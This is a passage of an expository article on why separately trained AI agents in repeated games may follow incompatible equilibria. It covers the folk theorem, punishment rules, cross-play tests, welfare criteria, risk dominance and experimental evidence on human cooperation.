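# Equilibrium selection failure among separately trained AI agents in repeated games

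## Repeated games and the many equilibria of the folk theorem

A repeated game models an ongoing relationship. The same players face the same choice each round, and each can base its decision on what the others did earlier. Economists used repeated games to study markets with a few large sellers, who compete in every period and can keep prices high without signing a contract. Researchers now also apply them to AI agents that set prices or bargain with one another.

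The folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, is that patient players can sustain cooperation without outside enforcement, because a player that cheats would lose future gains. They can do so in very many ways, which differ in how much each player gains and what happens to a player that cheats. An equilibrium selection failure occurs when every player follows its part of an equilibrium, but the parts come from different equilibria. Separately trained AI agents are obvious candidates for this failure, since each learned its part with a partner it may never meet again.

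### The stage game and the basic terms

The stage game is the single-round game that the players repeat. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs used from here on are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

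Defecting gives a player one unit more whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). If they play only once, both players therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

A strategy in the repeated game specifies an action for every possible history of play. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and reward, call this a policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches the two vocabularies term by term and concludes that agents whose policies don't depend on past play can sustain only what is already stable in the stage game, which here is mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough to sustain cooperation.

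The discount factor, γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can represent the agent's patience or the chance that there will be another round. A payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying a discounted total by (1 − γ) converts it to an average per round, on the same scale as the payoffs in the table.

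Cooperation is possible partly because no player knows which round will be the last. If both knew, they would defect in that round because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting this, they would also defect in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Whether a strategy is part of an equilibrium therefore depends on the other players' strategies.

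A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it plays its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's harshest action is to defect, and the player's best response is to defect too, which gives a minimax payoff of 1.

### How patience makes cooperation stable

A player using a trigger strategy follows an expected course of play, called the equilibrium path, until someone departs from it, and then switches to a punishment. The harshest simple case is grim trigger, where a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

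Suppose both players use it. Each earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects takes 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is stable if the first is at least as large as the second:

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying through by (1 − γ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3γ, and so

γ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a player gains by cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating and the punishment payoff. At γ = 0.2, cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating 4.25, so a player does better by cheating. At γ = 0.5, cooperation is worth 6 and cheating 5, so a player does better by cooperating.

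Garrido-Merchán does the same calculation with a payoff of 5 for the lone defector, which raises the threshold to 1/2. The paper warns experimenters that finding defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 in this game only measures the threshold and is not evidence about the learning algorithm.

Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because both players always defecting, regardless of what has happened, is also an equilibrium at every discount factor γ.

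### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation and mutual defection. By varying their actions from round to round, they can reach any weighted average of the four payoff pairs in the table. These averages form the set of feasible payoffs, a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4).

No player will accept less than its minimax payoff in equilibrium, since it could do better on its own. This rules out the parts of the figure where either player gets less than 1, leaving two-thirds of the original area. The remaining region runs from mutual defection at (1, 1) to (3, 3), with two other corners near (3.67, 1) and (1, 3.67), where one player takes nearly all the gains.

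The folk theorem is that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than its minimax payoff. For any such payoffs, there is a threshold below 1 such that the repeated game has an equilibrium with those payoffs whenever the discount factor is above the threshold. The basic version assumes that every player sees what the others did, and that players can base their choices on a public random signal, such as a coin toss everyone sees. Without the signal, they can alternate between actions and come as close to the target payoffs as they like.

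The result got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the basic version in a few lines. The players follow a path of play that yields the target payoffs. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. A departure therefore brings a gain for one round and a loss in every round that follows. If γ is close enough to 1, the loss outweighs the gain, and nobody departs.

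A weakness of this argument is that keeping an offender's payoff low may hurt the punishers too, and once the offence has happened they might prefer to let it go. A threat that nobody would carry out does little to support cooperation. Most later theory therefore requires subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which somebody has cheated.

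Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the difficulty with a milder punishment. ("Supergame" was the word for an endlessly repeated game.) After any player deviates, everyone plays an equilibrium of the stage game forever. No player can gain by deviating from that equilibrium, so the punishment needs no further enforcement. The result is narrower, because the method supports only payoffs that are better for every player than that stage-game equilibrium. This restriction makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is both the stage-game equilibrium and the worst that players can impose on each other. In other games, including some models of competition between two firms, harsher punishments support outcomes that Friedman's cannot.

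Earlier proofs with harsher punishments assumed that players do not discount the future. In those proofs, anyone who fails to punish faces punishment, anyone who fails to impose that punishment faces another, and so on, with each punishment possibly longer than the last. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example in which these threats fail under discounting, because lengthening an already long punishment hardly makes it worse when distant rounds count for little.

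Their solution for two players is a punishment of fixed length. After any departure from the equilibrium path, each player holds the other to its minimax payoff for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the path. If either departs during the punishment, the count starts again. The punishment must be long enough to wipe out the gain from cheating, but short enough that a player sitting through it still averages more than its minimax payoff and so prefers finishing it to restarting it. Such a length always exists if the players are patient enough.

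With three or more players, the players may not all be able to punish one another fully at once. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, the others punish the offender and are then rewarded slightly for doing so. This requires a condition they call full dimensionality, which means that the players' payoffs can move independently, so the punishers can be rewarded without also rewarding the offender.

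Their example of three players with identical payoffs shows why the condition matters. Each player gets 1 if all three make the same choice out of two, and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are, because they cannot punish one player without punishing all three. Such games are unusual, and two-player games don't need the condition.

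### What the theorem leaves open

An equilibrium consists of a path of play, which fixes each player's share of the gains, and a response to departures from that path. The folk theorem shows which equilibria are possible, but it does not predict which path or response the players will choose.

Equilibria can differ, first, in how they divide the payoffs. Instead of always cooperating, the players might follow a two-round cycle. In odd rounds both cooperate, and in even rounds the first player defects while the second cooperates. The long-run averages are 3.5 for the first player and 1.5 for the second. The second player does badly, but still better than the 1 it would get from endless mutual defection, so the threat of grim trigger can keep it cooperating.

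This agent needs more patience to keep to the arrangement. It gains most from cheating in the odd rounds, when it could take 4 at once and avoid the 0 due next. At that point, conforming is worth 3/(1 − γ²) and cheating is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so conforming is better only if γ is above roughly 0.77. An agent with γ = 0.9 could therefore end up in a stable arrangement that gives each player 3 per round, or in an equally stable one that gives that agent about half as much.

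The prisoner's dilemma makes this problem look easier than it usually is. Most people would call steady cooperation the natural choice there, because it splits the gains equally and produces the largest total, 6 per round against 5 in the cycle. In games where the players' positions differ, the path that splits the gains equally may not be the one that produces the largest total.

Even when it is settled how the payoffs are divided, players can respond to departures from cooperation in different ways, because many punishment rules support the same path of steady cooperation. The table lists some of these rules, each with the smallest discount factor at which two players using it are in equilibrium.

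| Rule | What follows a single defection, if both then keep to the rule | Smallest γ |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Mutual defection forever | 0.33 |
| Three-round punishment | Mutual defection for three rounds, then cooperation | 0.34 |
| Two-round punishment | Mutual defection for two rounds, then cooperation | 0.37 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Mutual defection for one round, then cooperation | 0.50 |
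| Tit-for-tat | The players take turns defecting, without end | 0.33 |

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. A player using tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous action. The thresholds for fixed-length punishments come from comparing the one unit a player gains by cheating with the two units it loses in each round of punishment. A shorter punishment therefore needs more patient players to deter cheating.

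Grim trigger and tit-for-tat require the same minimum discount factor here only because of the payoffs chosen. When the lone defector receives 5, Garrido-Merchán finds that tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of at least 2/3, while grim trigger needs at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat also has the weakness described earlier. In the game used here, when γ is above 1/3, a player whose partner has just defected would do better to overlook the defection than to retaliate, provided the partner keeps using tit-for-tat.

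Some rules cannot sustain full cooperation, however patient the players are. If one player retaliates only after two defections in a row, the other can defect every second round without being punished, and receives alternating payoffs of 4 and 3.

As long as no agent departs from the path, all the rules in the table produce the same play, so someone who watched two agents cooperate for a million rounds could not tell which rule either was using, or whether it had any. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) give a small example in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They imagine two pairs of agents that have learned to cooperate in training. In one pair, both agents use win-stay, lose-shift. In the other, tit-for-tat plays against an agent that always cooperates. Every agent has a perfect record of cooperation with its own partner, but the agent that always cooperates never punishes defection,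 so an opponent that always defects can exploit it indefinitely. Its pair is not in equilibrium, since its partner could gain by defecting.

The share is separate from the punishment trigger, which is the rule in a strategy for when the other player has broken the arrangement, but the two are connected because what counts as a breach depends on the path. A defection by the first player in an even round is part of the arrangement in the two-round cycle, but under steady cooperation it is a breach and triggers whatever punishment the second player's strategy contains.

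Reporting that two agents have reached an equilibrium is therefore uninformative. Garrido-Merchán observes that in the prisoner's dilemma the statement "conveys almost nothing", because it rules out only payoffs that are infeasible or below the minimax level.

Learning may not narrow the set of equilibria in general. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) studied several standard learning methods in repeated games where agents remember a limited number of rounds, and obtained a folk-theorem-style result for the payoffs that learning can reach. A particular learning rule can still favour some equilibria over others, as Wang and Wu (2026) prove for one family of rules in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, but two developers would then need rules that favour the same equilibria.

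### Self-play, cross-play and separate training

Developers commonly train an agent against copies of itself or with a fixed partner. Self-play is play between copies of one agent or between agents that trained together. Cross-play is play between agents from separate training runs. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play as an easy test of whether a training method produces agents capable of zero-shot coordination, which means working from the first encounter with partners they have never trained with.

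A researcher trains several pairs of agents in separate runs, then matches the first player from each run with the second player from every run. The scores form a square grid, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores in the other cells. If the average off the diagonal is much lower, the agents depend on conventions that only their own partners share. The agents tested are usually frozen policies, which no longer learn, so they cannot correct an initial mismatch.

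Most of this research concerns games in which all players receive the same reward, so one number per cell is enough. In a repeated game with conflicting interests, each cell needs two numbers, one for each player, because an average of 2.5 could mean that both agents earned 2.5 or that one earned 3.5 and the other 1.5.

How much we can learn from a cross-play score also depends on what "separately trained" means. In the weakest sense, the agents come from the same program run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls this case intra-algorithm cross-play and distinguishes it from inter-algorithm cross-play, where the partner comes from a different training method.

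Developers who agree on a method but write their own code for it fall between these two cases. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing separate code makes a difference. They trained 176 policies with Other-Play, a method designed to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions, in 22 versions that differed in details such as network architecture and learning-rate schedule. They excluded 11 versions that played too poorly even with their own partners. Among the rest, agents from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89 on average, and agents from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the statistical error.

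For that method, changing the seed was a fair substitute for changing the code. But the finding covers a single cooperative game with a shared reward, and every agent in it came from a method that the parties had agreed on beforehand. It is weak evidence about agents from different developers who agreed on nothing. They may choose different algorithms and discount factors, and they may reward their agents for different ideas of a fair division. Their agents may also face different circumstances, such as the unequal production costs in Luo and colleagues' tests of pricing agents. Runs that differ only in their seeds hold all of these factors fixed, so good cross-play among them does not rule out a coordination failure between two companies' products.

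## Which equilibrium each developer's agent might learn

Two companies could train compatible agents without consulting each other if some general rule led both to the same equilibrium. Game theorists have proposed many such rules. Some compare equilibria by how they divide the gains, and others by how risky they are to play or how easily a learning process reaches them. How well a rule works depends on whether the players prefer different equilibria.

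### Three kinds of coordination problem

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) classify games with several efficient equilibria by how far the players agree about which is best. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less. Their examples are small games in which two players each choose B or S, and both get 0 if their choices differ. The letters come from the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

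| Game | Both choose B | Both choose S |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the pure coordination game, the players don't care which choice they share, much as drivers don't care which side of the road everyone uses. Developers could agree on a choice by exchanging a single message beforehand. Without that message, one company's agent may learn to choose B and the other's to choose S, because the payoffs favor neither, and each will do perfectly with its own training partner. A welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all players together, can't help because it gives both equilibria the same score.

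In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, the row player would rather share B and the column player would rather share S. This makes it a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient equilibria that the players rank differently. An obvious compromise is to toss a coin that both can see, which gives each player 2.5 on average. The coin maximises both the smallest payoff and the product of the payoffs, but the sum is 5 whether the players toss the coin, always share B or always share S. Stastny and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they argue that every impartial welfare function (one whose score stays the same if the players swap payoffs) selects the coin. Two developers who both maximise the sum could still train incompatible agents.

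The players may also have no coin to look at. In that case, the only equilibrium of a single round that treats them alike has each choosing its own favourite with probability 3/5. Their choices then match only 48% of the time, and they average 1.2 each, less than either would get by always giving way. In a repeated game they can take turns instead, but they have to start with the same choice. If both agents have learned to alternate but one starts with B and the other with S, their choices will differ in every round.

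Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) describe this as two levels of coordination in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*. Players have to select an equilibrium before play begins, and some equilibria also require them to coordinate their actions during play. A public coin helps only with coordinating actions, because the players must already have agreed to use a fair coin and decided which side means B. Marris and colleagues point out that choosing the equilibrium with the largest total payoff may not identify a single equilibrium, since several can tie. They propose a criterion that avoids ties by picking the equilibrium that spreads probability as evenly as possible over the combinations of actions. Two developers would select the same equilibrium this way only if both adopted the criterion.

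### Dividing the gains when positions differ

In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, choosing between the two equilibria with a fair coin no longer gives the players equal payoffs, and there is no obvious compromise. Each of three standard welfare functions is maximized by a different outcome. The table shows the scores, with the best in each column in bold.

| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Sum | Smallest payoff | Product |
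|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share B | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always share S | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin between B and S | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

Allowing other mixtures of B and S doesn't change these answers. If the players both choose B a fraction p of the time and both choose S otherwise, their average payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = 1/2. The sum is 4 + p, which is highest when they always choose B. The smaller payoff is 2 − p, which is highest when they always choose S.

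Welfare functions rule out some outcomes. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibria worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). The column player slightly prefers the second, but no impartial welfare function ranks it higher, so developers with quite different ideas of fairness could agree to reject it. Agreement is harder when several reasonable principles point to different equilibria, as they do in the table. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they also tested how it affects trained agents.

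Developers who try to agree on a welfare function first would face the same conflict, because in this game the players' interests in the rules are as opposed as their interests in the outcomes. The row player gets 4 under the sum, 3 under the product and 2 under the smallest payoff, while the column player gets 1, 1.5 and 2. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that there are incompatibility problems "all the way down", because choosing a rule for the bargaining problem is another bargaining problem. The essay accepts that capable agents might reason their way to principles they can all live with, but says there is no guarantee that training will produce agents that reason like this.

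People don't all share one rule either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay cites work by Henrich and colleagues, who found that average offers by Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. If upbringing can shift people's idea of an acceptable offer that far, different training might do the same to AI agents, though this is only an analogy. The evidence that people from different cultures bargain worse with each other is weaker, and the essay notes that distrust of strangers could explain it.

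Developers who agree on a welfare function in words may still apply it differently, because some of these functions depend on the units of reward. Doubling all of an agent's rewards does not change its incentives. But doubling the column player's payoffs in the asymmetric game changes the two equilibria to (4, 2) and (2, 4). The sum is now 6 for both, and the smallest payoff is highest under the fair coin, which gives each player 3. Of the three functions, only the product selects the same arrangement as before.

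Maximising the product also has a drawback, because it can give an agent a smaller share for being averse to risk. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with the division of a pie. A risk-neutral agent values its share at its size, and a risk-averse agent values its share at the square root of its size. Maximising the product gives the risk-neutral agent 2/3 of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which each agent gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained, gives it 0.618, and maximising the sum would give it 3/4.

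### Taking turns in an unequal game

Repeating a game gives players more ways to divide the gains, because they can take turns in any proportion. In the game of Chicken, each player either yields or presses on, and if both press on they collide, which is worse for each than yielding. In an asymmetric version, if only player 1 yields, player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2. If only player 2 yields, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1.

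Both outcomes are equilibria of the stage game, so any fixed schedule that switches between them is an equilibrium of the repeated game at every discount factor, with no need for punishment. The table lists four schedules and what each maximises among schedules that use only these two outcomes.

| Schedule | Player 1's average | Player 2's average | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 always yields | 5 | −1 | Sum of payoffs |
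| Strict alternation | 1.75 | 0.5 | Product of gains over minimax |
| Player 1 yields 12 times for every 7 times player 2 does | 0.89 | 0.89 | Smallest payoff |
| Player 1 yields 13 times for every 6 times player 2 does | 0.55 | 1.05 | Smallest gain over minimax |

Alternation gives the players equal numbers of turns, and the 12-to-7 schedule gives them equal payoffs. Player 1 gets −1.5 in twelve rounds and 5 in seven, for a total of 17. Player 2 gets 2 in twelve rounds and −1 in seven, also for a total of 17, so each averages 17/19 per round.

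Measuring gains from the minimax payoffs changes the answer again. Player 1 can secure −1.5 by always yielding, and player 2 can secure −1. Player 2 could argue for more than an equal payoff because it can force player 1 to a lower payoff than player 1 can force on it. The 13-to-6 schedule accounts for this by leaving both players about 2.05 above their minimax payoffs.

None of these proportions determines the order of play. There are 50,388 ways to place player 2's seven yielding rounds in a cycle of nineteen, and agents following different orders would collide in some rounds even if they agreed exactly on the division.

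A bargaining procedure can narrow the set of possible equilibria. In the alternating-offers model, two players take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each refusal delays the payoff by a round. Garrido-Merchán shows that the first proposer gets 1/(1 + γ) of the pie when both players have discount factor γ. That share is 2/3 at γ = 0.5 but only 0.526 at γ = 0.9, so moving first gives little advantage when both players are patient. The prediction is definite only because the model fixes who proposes first and assumes that both players know each other's patience. Separately trained agents that have never met may have no set procedure and may not know each other's patience.

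### Focal points

People often coordinate without any theory of fairness by looking for what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone involved. It might stand out because of its name or position, or because it is the only one that treats both players alike. An equal split is focal in many negotiations, and steady cooperation is focal in the prisoner's dilemma.

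Stastny and colleagues note that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, which is a natural one for the players to look for, while an asymmetric bargaining problem may have no equally natural solution. It may also have more than one. In the Chicken game above, equal turns and equal payoffs both seem obviously fair, but one player does better with equal turns and the other with equal payoffs.

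A focal point works only if both players notice the same features. An agent that learns purely from reward may receive its actions only as numbered options, and two developers may number them differently. Language models, however, learn from human writing and may have absorbed what people find salient.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who published a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, proposed two criteria that depend only on payoffs. Under one of them, payoff dominance, an equilibrium dominates another if it gives every player more. This criterion can't decide between the efficient equilibria of a bargaining problem, because moving from one to another always makes somebody worse off.

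Risk dominance concerns how safe an equilibrium is for a player who is unsure what their partner will do. In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant option is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

The two criteria conflict in the stag hunt. Garrido-Merchán uses a version in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 1. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant. But a hunter with no idea what the other will do expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is risk-dominant. If two developers trained their agents on different criteria, one agent would hunt stag and the other hare.

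When the players' positions differ, Harsanyi and Selten compare equilibria by multiplying what each player would lose by being the only one to leave. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the players would lose 4 and 1 by leaving shared B, and 2 and 2 by leaving shared S, so both products are 4. In the symmetric version, both products are 6. Risk dominance therefore selects neither equilibrium in either game.

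### Where learning tends to settle

An agent's developer may never choose a criterion and may instead accept whatever equilibrium training produces. For some simple learning rules, theorists can predict that equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its choice and usually picks the option with the higher payoff, but sometimes makes a mistake. Garrido-Merchán calculates the share of time that agents using this rule spend in each outcome of the stag hunt. When mistakes are common, both agents hunt hare 43% of the time and both hunt stag 26% of the time. When mistakes are less common, the figures are 85% and 12%, and when they are very rare, both agents hunt hare 99.995% of the time.

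An equilibrium is stochastically stable if play stays concentrated there as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In this stag hunt, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, although both agents would earn more if they both hunted stag. Garrido-Merchán stresses that more data or a larger network would not change the result.

If every developer used such a rule, their agents might well reach the same equilibrium. But the prediction is hard to extend beyond small games because the calculation grows exponentially with the size of the game. According to Garrido-Merchán, finding a practical way to forecast which convention a learning rule will produce is an open problem. Repeated games are especially difficult because even the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many strategies.

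The results of common training methods also depend heavily on the agents' initial policies. Policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method, repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that increases its reward. Theorists have proved that it converges if it starts close enough to a stable equilibrium, but this doesn't tell a developer which equilibrium a given run will reach. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents learned to cooperate in a stag hunt, starting them from each point on a 21 × 21 grid of initial policies. Plain policy gradient reached cooperation from 27% of the starting points. A method that also accounts for how each agent's behaviour affects its partner's learning reached it from 42.6%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, plain policy gradient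 succeeded in 8% of cases, and methods that account for the partner's learning succeeded in 32% to 37%.

Suppose two developers each train a pair of agents on that stag hunt with plain policy gradient, from starting points chosen independently on the grid. If every run that fails to reach cooperation settles on hare, the two pairs will reach different equilibria about 39% of the time. If only one developer uses the method that considers the partner, the figure rises to about 47%.

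### Risk dominance in the repeated dilemma

The same reasoning about risk applies to the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where grim trigger is an equilibrium once γ reaches 1/3. That threshold is for a player who is certain that its partner also uses grim trigger. Suppose instead that the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to defect in every round.

A player using grim trigger earns 3/(1 − γ) against grim trigger and γ/(1 − γ) against constant defection, because it loses the first round and gets 1 per round afterwards. A player who always defects earns 4 + γ/(1 − γ) against grim trigger and 1/(1 − γ) against another constant defector. Grim trigger does at least as well on average if

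3/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ) + 1/(1 − γ).

This simplifies to 3 ≥ 4(1 − γ) + 1, and so to γ ≥ 1/2.

When γ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one. In this game, a player should cooperate only if its confidence that its partner uses grim trigger is at least (1 − γ)/(2γ). This threshold is 75% at γ = 0.4, 50% at γ = 0.5 and about 6% at γ = 0.9.

The usual equilibrium threshold also doesn't depend on the payoff a player gets for cooperating while its partner defects. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski take this payoff into account and find that constant defection risk-dominates every cooperative equilibrium over a significant range of payoffs and discount factors. If this payoff were −3 instead of 0, for instance, grim trigger would still be an equilibrium from γ = 1/3, but risk-dominant only from about 0.71.

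### How people play repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters recreate repeated games by ending each one at random, so the chance of another round acts as the discount factor. Participants typically play many such games in a session, with changing partners. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and discount factor. The table shows the percentage of participants who cooperated in the first round.

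| Games in which mutual cooperation is | First game played | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| An equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Both thresholds therefore help predict what people do, especially once they have some experience, but risk dominance is more useful. Where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate about as rarely as they do in a game played only once. They conclude that many economists are wrong to assume that players will cooperate whenever cooperation is an equilibrium.

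A discount factor above the risk-dominance threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In one experiment the threshold was 0.67 and the discount factor was 0.8, yet only 44% of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with serious doubts that their partner would cooperate.

The survey discusses a game from a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan that has the same payoffs as the dilemma used here, apart from their scale. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a statistical model to the pooled data to estimate how people would play this game. By their fifteenth game, an estimated 20% would open with cooperation at γ = 0.105, 50% at γ = 0.5, and 81% at γ = 0.895, so cooperation becomes the majority choice roughly at the risk-dominance threshold of 1/2. But even when 81% open with cooperation,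 two people matched at random would open differently about 31% of the time.

Participants were also 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, though their new partner was usually somebody else. A previous game that lasted 15 rounds instead of five raised the chance by about 6 points. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people whose initial expectations lie close to the dividing line could end up behaving very differently depending on which games they happened to play. Agents trained with different partners could diverge in the same way, although we can infer little about the size of the effect in a learning algorithm from its size in people.

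### Choosing among punishment triggers

Most of these rules concern the path of play. Stastny and colleagues define a norm more broadly, as a set of acceptable policies, a rule for judging whether someone has broken the norm, and a policy for punishing them.

A welfare function doesn't help in choosing a punishment rule, because two agents that keep cooperating get 3 each under any such rule. Risk dominance helps a little. For each rule from the previous section, the table gives the smallest discount factor at which the rule is an equilibrium and the smallest at which it is risk-dominant against constant defection.

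| Rule | Equilibrium from γ = | Risk-dominant from γ = |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Three-round punishment | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Two-round punishment | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.50 | Never |

Shorter punishments are riskier because a constant defector can exploit a player again if that player goes back to cooperating too soon. A punishment of k rounds requires γ + γ² + … + γᵏ to be at least 1. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for a single round, so it would need γ = 1.

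Risk dominance can't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat. Both earn the same against a constant defector, and they cooperate forever when they play each other. Noisy learning can't distinguish them either if the agents choose among whole strategies and carry them out perfectly, because neither ever earns more than the other. The difference affects payoffs only when a player defects once, by mistake or as an experiment, and then returns to cooperation. An agent's punishment rule may therefore depend on which defections it happened to encounter in training.

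People haven't settled on one rule. The survey includes an experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel at γ = 0.75 with payoffs close to those used here. An estimated 39% of participants used tit-for-tat, 32% used grim trigger and 14% always defected. These three strategies account for most participants in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which the survey reports strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift was not common in any of the 17.

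People's strategies are hard to infer from their choices because those who cooperate throughout never reveal how they would punish defection. In a game where defecting gained players very little, one analysis of choices estimated that 55% of people used tit-for-tat and 2% used grim trigger. A later experiment asked different participants to specify strategies for the same game, and 30% chose tit-for-tat while 35% chose grim trigger. Dal Bó and Fréchette nevertheless report that the two methods broadly agree when researchers apply both to the same people.

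In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) explains similar behaviour with a different rule, called Semi-Grim. A player using it cooperates after mutual cooperation, defects after mutual defection, and chooses at random if only one player defected. Breitmoser shows that a discount-factor threshold that had predicted cooperation well in experiments also implies a Semi-Grim equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute a later version of this account because five simple rules with no randomising fit 84% of experienced play in games that lasted more than one round.

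*It's Payback time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, re-examines an experiment in which the players' intended actions sometimes failed. Earlier researchers had attributed much of the play to the tit-for-tat family. The paper finds that most of it fits Payback, a similar rule that, unlike tit-for-tat, can form an equilibrium under those conditions.

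## What happens when strategies from different equilibria meet

In some games it doesn't matter if the players pick different equilibria. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves the same for security games, in which a defender chooses which targets to cover and an attacker chooses where to strike, so security games have effectively no equilibrium selection problem. Games with gains from cooperation lack this property. In the examples below, players who follow different equilibria lose anywhere from nothing to more than they stood to gain.

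### Two ideas of the right share

The simplest case is the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game from the previous section, where the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and (0, 0) otherwise. Both players always choosing B is one equilibrium, and both always choosing S is another. If a row player that learned to always choose B meets a column player that learned to always choose S, both get 0 in every round, although each is doing what worked with its training partner.

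Strategies in a repeated game can react to a mismatch, so the agents' payoffs need not be zero. But Stastny and colleagues derive a limit on these payoffs from the definition of equilibrium. The column agent comes from an equilibrium in which its partner earns 2 per round. If another strategy could earn more than 2 against it, its training partner would have gained by switching, and the pair would not have been in equilibrium. The row agent therefore gets at most 2. By the same argument, the column agent gets at most 1, which is what the row agent's training partner earned. To reach (2, 1), the agents would have to both play B in a third of the rounds, both play S in another third, and choose differently in the rest.

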